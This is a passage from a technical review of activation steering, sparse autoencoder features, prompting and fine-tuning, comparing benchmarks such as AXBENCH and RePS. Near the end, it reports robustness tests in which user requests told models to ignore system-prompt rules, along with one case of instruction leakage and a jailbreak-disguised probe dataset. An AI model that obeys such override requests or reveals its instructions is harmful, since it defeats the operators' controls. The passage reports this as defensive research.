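Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives the target answer a probability of about 0.5. All four models fell to about that level in their worst condition. Gemma passed because it started at only 0.58, and a drop from there to 0.5 keeps 86% of the starting probability. A model that drops to 0.5 from 0.77 keeps 65% and fails.

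A better measure would be the share of the steering gain that remains, but calculating it requires the unsteered model's score under the same conditions, which Ding and colleagues do not report for these tests. Without that score, readers cannot tell whether the changed prompts cancelled the steering or made the questions too hard for the model to answer. *FaithSteer-BENCH* also does not test whether side effects get worse under these conditions, so a steering method that passes it would still need Goyal and Daumé's tests.

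### Forecasting which behaviours will change

Testing every behaviour requires generating and scoring many texts. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours, from conciseness to refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The study used difference-in-means vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts. It generated about 128,000 texts per model, and another language model scored each text for every behaviour.

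Ong and colleagues found a significant side effect in between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. A typical side effect changed the score by 0.20–0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. About 64% of the variance came from one pattern, in which steering made answers either terser or more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative. Researchers steering towards an unrelated trait should therefore check whether the answers have also become more or less elaborate. These figures may leave out some side effects, because Ong and colleagues average each effect over all prompts, so opposite changes cancel out.

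The cosine similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. It cannot predict them well because it is the same whichever vector is used for steering, while the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, whereas steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

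A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal either. This conflicts with *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, which found that similarity predicted how much a vector weakened a model's safety. The two studies used different vectors and prompts, so they may both be right, but low similarity does not guarantee that a vector is safe.

Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only unsteered text. They learn a map from changes at the steered layer to changes in activations four to five layers later, and train a linear probe for each behaviour at the later layer. They then pass a steering vector through the map and apply the probes to the result. For the major side effects it flags, the method correctly predicts whether the behaviour will increase or decrease in 68–78% of cases, which makes it useful for deciding what to test despite its errors.

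### Forecasting the side effects of SAE features

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) similarly asks whether one can predict which sparse autoencoder features will steer with few side effects before steering with any of them. For each of four models, Duan took 300 features from a dictionary and added each feature's decoder vector at the last token of Wikipedia passages.

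Duan's first measure is stability, or how consistently a feature changes the model's output. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the scores of all tokens in passage $i$, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over $n$ passages, then

$$S = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta), \qquad S_{\text{abs}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\big|$$

The absolute version can hide reversals. If a feature changes the output by $v$ in three quarters of the passages and by $-v$ in the rest, the average change is $0.5v$, so $S$ is 0.5 but $S_{\text{abs}}$ is 1, the highest possible value.

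The other measure is collateral spread. It counts how many features in a later layer change by more than 0.05, and divides this by the size of the change in the token scores:

$$\tilde C = \frac{\text{average number of later features that change}}{\text{average of } \|\Delta_i\|}$$

The predictors need no steering. They include how crowded a feature's decoder vector is by similar ones, how often the feature is active along with others, and how strongly its decoder vector would change the token scores if it went straight to the output. Duan fits a linear formula to some of the features and tests its predictions on the rest. The correlations below are rank correlations, and the last column compares features that the formula predicted to be clean with those it predicted to be messy, on new passages:

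| Model | Correlation for $S$ | Correlation for number of later features changed | Strongest single predictor | Advantage of "clean" features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding | More stable, less spread |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct effect on token scores | More stable |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of encoder vector | Slightly less spread |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct effect on token scores | Less spread |

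These correlations are well above those from predictors based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active. But a rule that works for one model may fail for another. For example, crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2, while geometry alone barely predicted spread in Pythia (correlation 0.09). In Gemma, no set of predictors could forecast $S_{\text{abs}}$.

The practical gains also varied with the model and dictionary size. In Llama, the features that Duan's formula rated clean had 26% less spread than those it rated messy (0.209 against 0.281), but they were not significantly more stable. In Gemma, the difference in spread was only 4%. When Llama's dictionary was four times as large, the advantage in spread disappeared, and a different set of predictors improved only stability.

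Stability was only about 0.2 in the two larger models, even for the features rated clean, compared with 0.6 in GPT-2 and almost 0.9 in Pythia. This agrees with Hoang and colleagues, who found that few features in the same layer of Gemma-2-2B had one consistent effect. Even the best of these features may therefore be unreliable.

Duan's measures also don't directly capture the behaviours that users care about. A feature could change many later features without making the model less safe, or change only a few and still weaken its refusals. Most of the experiments used a mild strength of 1, and in GPT-2 the advantage in spread already weakened at a strength of 2. Someone with hundreds of candidate features could use the forecast to decide which to try first, but would still need to test the chosen one on actual behaviour, including under attack.

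## Choosing between directions, features, prompts and fine-tuning

Someone who wants a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge can ask it to instead of steering it. Because steering has side effects, it is worth using only where it works better than a prompt or fine-tuning. Until 2025, no benchmark compared all of these methods on the same concepts.

### The alternatives to steering

Prompting adds an instruction to the text that the model reads. For each concept in AXBENCH, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include that concept in the answers, and this instruction comes before the user's request.

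Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it on examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them, which is expensive, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + UV^\top$$

$U$ and $V$ have only $r$ columns each. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $r$ is 4, training adjusts 32,768 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

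Low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT) leaves the weights alone and learns how to change the activations of the prompt's tokens:

$$h' = h + R^\top(Ah + b - Rh)$$

The $r$ rows of $R$ are directions at right angles to one another, and $Rh$ gives the activation's reading along each one. LoReFT replaces these readings with new ones, $Ah + b$, which can depend on the activation. If $A$ is zero, LoReFT sets each reading to a fixed value, much as clamping does to a feature. LoReFT therefore lies between fine-tuning and steering.

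### Detection and steering in AXBENCH

Wu and colleagues tested these methods at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. At each layer, they used 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for SAE features, such as "terms related to apple trees", so each concept has a feature that supposedly represents it. The other methods learn each concept from 144 labelled responses.

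In the detection task, a method has to tell new texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. The score is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Detection method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
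| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Asking a language model | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.912 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 |
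| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 |

Simple methods did best, and a detector that only counts words did almost as well. Many of the concepts must therefore be detectable from vocabulary alone, which makes this a fairly easy test.

The steering task uses ten instructions per concept, five for tuning the strength and five for the final score. GPT-4o-mini rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and the benchmark combines the three ratings with a harmonic mean:

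$$s = \frac{3}{\frac1{s_{\text{concept}}} + \frac1{s_{\text{instruction}}} + \frac1{s_{\text{fluency}}}}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. When Jørgensen and Hansen turned up an alcohol feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking, which scored 1.5. When they turned up a China feature and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model replied with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it ignored the question.

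| Steering method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
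| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

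These averages are easier to interpret as numbers of usable responses. A response with no zero ratings scores at least 1 and at most 2, and any other response scores 0. If a share $q$ of the responses has no zeros, the average $\bar s$ must lie between $q$ and $2q$, so

$$\frac{\bar s}{2} \le q \le \bar s$$

An SAE average of 0.165 means between 8% and 16.5% of responses were at least minimally acceptable on all three criteria, compared with 45% to 89% for prompts.

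This calculation works only if the benchmark combines the ratings for each response before averaging across responses, and Jørgensen and Hansen confirm that it does. Averaging each rating across responses first could give a high score even if every response failed. For example, if half of the responses got 2, 0 and 2 and the other half got 0, 2 and 2, the average ratings would be 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

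### Detecting well and steering badly

Linear probes were nearly the best at detection but among the worst at steering. This fits the earlier formality example, in which the direction that best told texts apart steered poorly when added.

The two SAE rows show how much of the features' poor performance is due to bad labels. If a feature's label is wrong, AXBENCH tests it on a concept that it doesn't represent. Wu and colleagues therefore also chose, for each concept, the feature that best separated the labelled examples. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries contained good detectors for most concepts. But the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Bad labels thus explain most of the gap in detection but none of the gap in steering, perhaps because the features that detect a concept are usually not the ones that produce it.

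Choosing features by their output helps more. Features that passed Arad and colleagues' output-score filter came fairly close to LoRA at both layers of the 9B model, although LoRA was tested on every concept, including those the filter had removed.

### Vectors with better training

A method can score poorly simply because nobody has trained it properly yet. The worst result in AXBENCH was for the supervised steering vector, which was trained to make the desired responses more probable and averaged 0.026. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors with the same objective, but multiplied the vector by a randomly chosen strength at each training step and searched more widely for good training settings. The average rose to 0.65, above LoRA's in the original benchmark.

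They also introduced a new objective, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). Each training example has a response with the concept, $y^+$, and an ordinary response to the same instruction, $y^-$. With the vector added, the model should prefer $y^+$:

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log P_w(y^+\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^-|}\log P_w(y^-\mid x)$$

$P_w$ is the probability with steering, $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, and $\beta$ gives more weight to $y^+$ if the unsteered model finds it unlikely. A second term, $\Delta^-$, swaps the two responses and takes the concept out of the activation instead of adding it:

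$$h' = h - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h\cdot w)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Minimising $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-)$ trains a single vector both to add the concept and to remove it. BiPO, an earlier objective of this kind, also pulled the steered model towards the original one, and its vectors scored at most 0.217. This is probably because the original model assigns very low probability to the desired responses. For example, it would hardly ever mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

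The table compares the methods on four models. The two Gemma 3 models had to answer at greater length and faced only 100 concepts, so their scores are not comparable with those of the Gemma 2 models:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
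| Vector, ordinary objective | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

A single trained vector beat the prompt in the smallest model and came within about a fifth of its score in the others. In the larger models, it did better than both forms of fine-tuning, but Wu and colleagues suspect that a more thorough search for training settings would have helped LoRA and LoReFT.

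These results reveal little about fine-tuning as companies practise it, because the fine-tuned models learned each concept from about a hundred examples. A developer who wants a permanent change in behaviour would normally collect far more.

### The case that AXBENCH underrates features

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal in defense of sparse autoencoders. AXBENCH starts with a concept and tests the feature that is supposed to represent it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with the features and look for a concept that fits each one. Their concepts come from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball".

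For every feature, they calculate the share of a post's tokens on which it is active. If this share exceeds a threshold, they predict that the post has a certain tag. They then score the predictions with a modified F1 score:

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $c$ is about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss.

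Suppose 100 posts are about baseball. One feature is active on 60 of them and on 5 other posts, and another is active on 80 of them and on 40 other posts. The ordinary F1 score is 0.73 for both, but the modified score is 0.57 for the first and 0.27 for the second. The method thus favours features that are rarely active on other subjects.

Jørgensen and Hansen discarded rare tags and features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs. When they steered Gemma-2-9B with these features, the scores on several forums were about as high as LoRA's in AXBENCH and far above the SAE scores reported there. Prompting still scored higher, but the gap nearly closed when they counted only whether the concept was present, so the features' remaining weakness is mainly in fluency and relevance.

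Differences in how the two studies intervene don't explain the improvement, because Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels and got scores as low as AXBENCH's. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a steering strength for each feature. Wu and colleagues also chose one for each concept and method, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that AXBENCH used a single strength for all features. AXBENCH used a constant strength only when tuning the training settings. Jørgensen and Hansen do choose strengths more carefully, by trying 20 values and tuning on 15 instructions at a time instead of five.

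The main difference is that the rebuttal keeps only the best matches. Suppose that 5% of a dictionary's features score 0.80 when used for steering and the rest score 0.13. A random sample averages about 0.16, and the best 5% average 0.80, although no feature has improved. Jørgensen and Hansen's results point to such an effect, because the selected features still steered better than the random ones when both were given their original Neuronpedia labels.

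The comparison with LoRA has a related weakness. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AXBENCH instead of training LoRA on the Stack Exchange topics. When they reran the prompts on these simpler topics, the prompts' scores rose, and LoRA's might have risen too. They also used thousands of human tags to choose the features, so a fair test would give difference-in-means or a trained vector the same tags to learn from.

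Some of the low scores may be due to errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini. With a feature for "training" turned up, the model drew a house using the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, and GPT-4o-mini rated the concept as absent. Jørgensen and Hansen also had a small group of Danish students rate responses. The students gave somewhat higher scores than GPT-4o-mini, but there was no clear sign that GPT-4o-mini favoured one method over another.

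The rebuttal is good evidence that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, and that supervised labels can find them. It does not show that the dictionary has such a feature for a concept chosen in advance. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well, and Jørgensen and Hansen do not know whether a better label, a better dictionary or something else would fix this.

### Detecting harmful requests

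Sparse autoencoders might still have an advantage in detection when new texts differ from the training examples. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it can learn accidental patterns in the training data. A probe that uses only a few sparse autoencoder features has fewer chances to do so, and might rely on the concept itself.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025 by training probes to recognise harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks and made some alarming texts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the texts contained. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and ran the final test on another 3,850, which used different jailbreaks and disguises.

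An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. This probe could use any number of features, but it also did significantly worse on the new prompts. The reconstruction must therefore leave out some of the information about harmful intent. Largely because of these and similar results, the team gave less priority to improving sparse autoencoders.

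### A comparison on 113 datasets

A single task may be unrepresentative, so a test on many tasks is more informative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared a linear classifier on up to 128 SAE features with five ordinary classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another.

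They chose from several methods the one that did best on validation data, then used it on test data. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the choices should improve the test result. They didn't simply count which method won each task because, with enough methods and datasets, some SAE probe will come out ahead by luck.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not help on average with as few as two training examples, or when one class was much rarer than the other. SAE probes did no better than ordinary probes when the training data contained wrong labels.

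SAE probes also tended to do worse on new kinds of text. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature had a detection score of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label referred to living rooms but not to the restriction to English.

Kantamneni and colleagues explain how a weak comparison could have produced an earlier result more favourable to SAE probes. When SAE probes used only a text's last token, they beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of the datasets. When they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%, but they then had far more text to work with than the ordinary probes did. Their share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens, by learning which ones to attend to.

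Among eight types of sparse autoencoder released between 2023 and 2024, the later ones were slightly better for probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that an autoencoder's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

Marks, another interpretability researcher, sees these results as evidence about a particular use of interpretability, not as a test of whether SAEs find the right concepts. Even a perfect dictionary might not yield better classifiers, because a classifier built from a few clean concepts doesn't necessarily generalise best. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap still counts against SAEs. A slightly worse probe would have been acceptable, but a much worse one suggests that the dictionary lacks the right concept or that harmful intent is not a single concept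 in the model.

Both positions are compatible with the practical conclusion that, when labelled examples of a concept exist, an ordinary probe takes less compute and detects the concept at least as well. The results are weaker evidence about discovering concepts, because someone had already chosen what to look for in each task.

### Reading a steering vector with an autoencoder

In principle, someone could use an SAE to break a vector from labelled examples into features, then remove the ones they don't want. A vector for honesty, for example, might consist of features for factual statements, apologies and formal language.

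Early attempts to break steering vectors down into SAE features gave mixed results. In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), Conmy and Nanda tried this on vectors for GPT-2 XL. A single anger feature steered better than the original anger vector, but a wedding vector was only partly interpretable. In other experiments, vectors rebuilt from their SAE features often lost much of their effect.

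Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found two reasons for this. They studied a difference-in-means vector for accepting correction, computed from 340 pairs of prompts at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. When they ran it through an autoencoder, the most active features were nearly the same as for a vector of zeros:

| Feature | Level for the steering vector | Level for a vector of zeros |
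|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

These features mostly reflect the autoencoder's own offsets rather than the vector's meaning. The encoder computes each feature's level as $\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot h + b_i)$, and activations contain a component that is present whatever the text is about. If that component always contributes −90 to $e_i\cdot h$, the autoencoder learns an offset $b_i$ of +90, which cancels it and keeps the feature off on most text.

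Subtracting one mean from the other removes this component from a difference-in-means vector. The offset then has nothing to cancel, so the feature's level is about 90. Making the vector ten times longer, to match the length of ordinary activations, does not restore the component.

An SAE also cannot represent what a steering vector subtracts. If a feature's average activation is 1 on the positive prompts and 4 on the negative ones, the vector should contain −3 units of it, but SAE activations cannot be negative. Of the features active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones, so this affects a large part of the vector.

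A negative component of the vector can even appear as a positive component of an unrelated feature. Feature 14004 was active mainly on the negative prompts, so the vector pointed away from it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but it pointed in almost the opposite direction to feature 14004, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. The autoencoder's decomposition of the vector included feature 3517 but not feature 14004.

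Mayne and colleagues propose running the autoencoder on the ordinary activations and subtracting afterwards:

$$\Delta z_i = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \big[z_i(h_j^+) - z_i(h_j^-)\big]$$

Here $h_j^+$ and $h_j^-$ are the activations for the two prompts in pair $j$. The inputs then resemble the autoencoder's training data, and $\Delta z_i$ can be negative. However, each pair needs two reconstructions, each with its own error. They did not test whether the resulting combination steers like the original vector. It would have to do so before anyone could treat it as an explanation of that vector. It is safer to treat the list as a set of guesses and remove each part in turn to see whether the steering effect changes.

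### Steering towards a known concept

A prompt is the obvious thing to try for a concept that people can describe. It takes minutes to write, needs no access to the model's activations, and scored highest on average in every comparison above. It is also the only one of these options available to most users of closed models.

Jørgensen and Hansen reply that prompting is an unfair baseline, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. This is a good reason not to conclude from AXBENCH that SAE features are meaningless. A feature can represent a concept correctly and still be a clumsy way to produce it in fluent text. But why the prompt works better doesn't matter to someone who just wants the behaviour.

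If a prompt is not enough and labelled examples are available, a difference-in-means vector takes the least compute, but a vector trained for its effect on the output usually works better. It is also worth searching a public dictionary, which sometimes contains a better direction, as it did for anger in GPT-2 XL. But there is little reason to train a new autoencoder just to steer towards a concept for which examples already exist.

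Choosing a method is harder when the available examples cannot isolate the concept. Suppose all the professors in a set of biographies are men and all the nurses are women. A classifier trained on them to recognise professions may learn to recognise gender instead, and the data cannot correct it. Researchers can look through the SAE features that the classifier relies on and remove those related to gender, without any examples of female professors. Marks considers this kind of problem a better reason for interpretability than the discovery of unexpected concepts. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so this task was easier than it had seemed. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up often in practice, because the effort might be better spent on improving the data.

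### Looking for concepts nobody has thought of

A dictionary has its clearest advantage when people don't yet know which concept to look for, because they need a concept before they can write a prompt or label a dataset. It can also reveal mistakes in data that people thought they understood. The DeepMind team noticed through SAE features that their harmful and harmless requests differed in format, such as whether they ended with a bracket. They corrected this before running the comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probes.

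Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. On a dataset of human and AI-written texts, one of the best features responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human ones often ended with a space. On a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and many of the labels were wrong.

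In both cases, they later found the same problem with an ordinary classifier, by checking which texts it responded to most. Such discoveries don't require an SAE, but an SAE can be more convenient because its dictionary offers several separate features with existing labels, while a classifier gives one direction that mixes everything useful for the task. The labels still need checking, since the feature that best identified places in Italy was labelled as being about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

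### Controlling a model in use

A company that offers a model to the public also has to consider how users will try to get around its controls. Users can write text that contradicts a prompt, which is a weakness that vectors don't have. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* measured this by using prompts and vectors to suppress a concept. The score works as before, except that a response gets 2 points for leaving the concept out completely.

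Prompting suppressed a concept better than a RePS vector when ordinary requests invited it, scoring 1.26 against 1.03 in Gemma-3-27B. The researchers then used 20 rules of the kind that companies put in system prompts and wrote requests that explicitly told the model to ignore its instructions. The prompt's score fell to 0.28 in the 27B model, while the vector scored 0.73. In the 12B model, the prompt scored 0.43 and the vector scored 0.87.

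The prompts were less robust in larger models, apparently because a model that is better at following instructions also follows the user's instruction to ignore earlier ones. Vectors were not always more robust than prompts, since in both Gemma 2 models a vector at the later of the two layers did worse.

In another attack, the user's message contained a long series of examples that broke the rule. The vector worked much better against this than a prompt placed before the message. A prompt placed after the message worked about as well but tended to make the model reveal the company's instructions.

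This advantage applies to a narrow kind of attack. The vector suppresses a concept such as a forbidden format, and the user cannot remove the change to the model's activations by prompting. Goyal and Daumé found that a vector that makes a model more helpful can also make it easier to jailbreak. Steering with features at a badly chosen strength can also greatly reduce accuracy, which a prompt for the same behaviour usually doesn't do.

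Fine-tuning suits permanent changes. Once a developer merges a LoRA correction into the weights, the model runs as fast as before and needs no special software. A vector is more practical when different users need different settings, because software can switch it on for one request and off for the next. Switching between several LoRA corrections takes extra computation.

All of these comparisons used fairly small models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models date from 2024 and the Gemma 3 models from early 2025, so they are well behind the best models of late 2026. In AXBENCH, the average score for prompting rose from about 0.71 in the 2B model to 1.07 in the 9B model, while the score for SAE features stayed at about 0.16. If that trend has continued, the gap is wider in today's leading models, but nobody has published the same comparison for one. The ranking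 of fine-tuning methods is less likely to carry over to leading models, since it already changed between the 2B and 27B models.

### Testing an explanation

Researchers sometimes steer a model to test a hypothesis about how it works, rather than to get a particular behaviour. For example, they may suspect that a certain feature represents regret and that the model uses it when writing sad endings. Asking the model for a sad story wouldn't test this, because the request could produce sadness without using that feature. Turning only that feature up or down tests the hypothesis directly.

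For this purpose, the relevant comparison is with random directions that disturb the model equally and with other features that are active on the same texts. It hardly matters that a prompt would produce more sadness and better prose. A feature that steers weakly can still provide good evidence if it changes the predicted behaviour much more than these controls do.

Jørgensen and Hansen see checking labels as the main use of feature steering, because a label based on the texts that activate a feature may reflect a quirk of the dataset. To their surprise, steering worked almost as well when they selected features only by how well their activity matched the tags, without filtering by output score. This suggests that, at least for simple topics, a carefully chosen label often describes both what activates a feature and what effect it has. Few of these experiments involved anything more complicated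 than a topic, so an explanation of a plan or a motive needs its own test.
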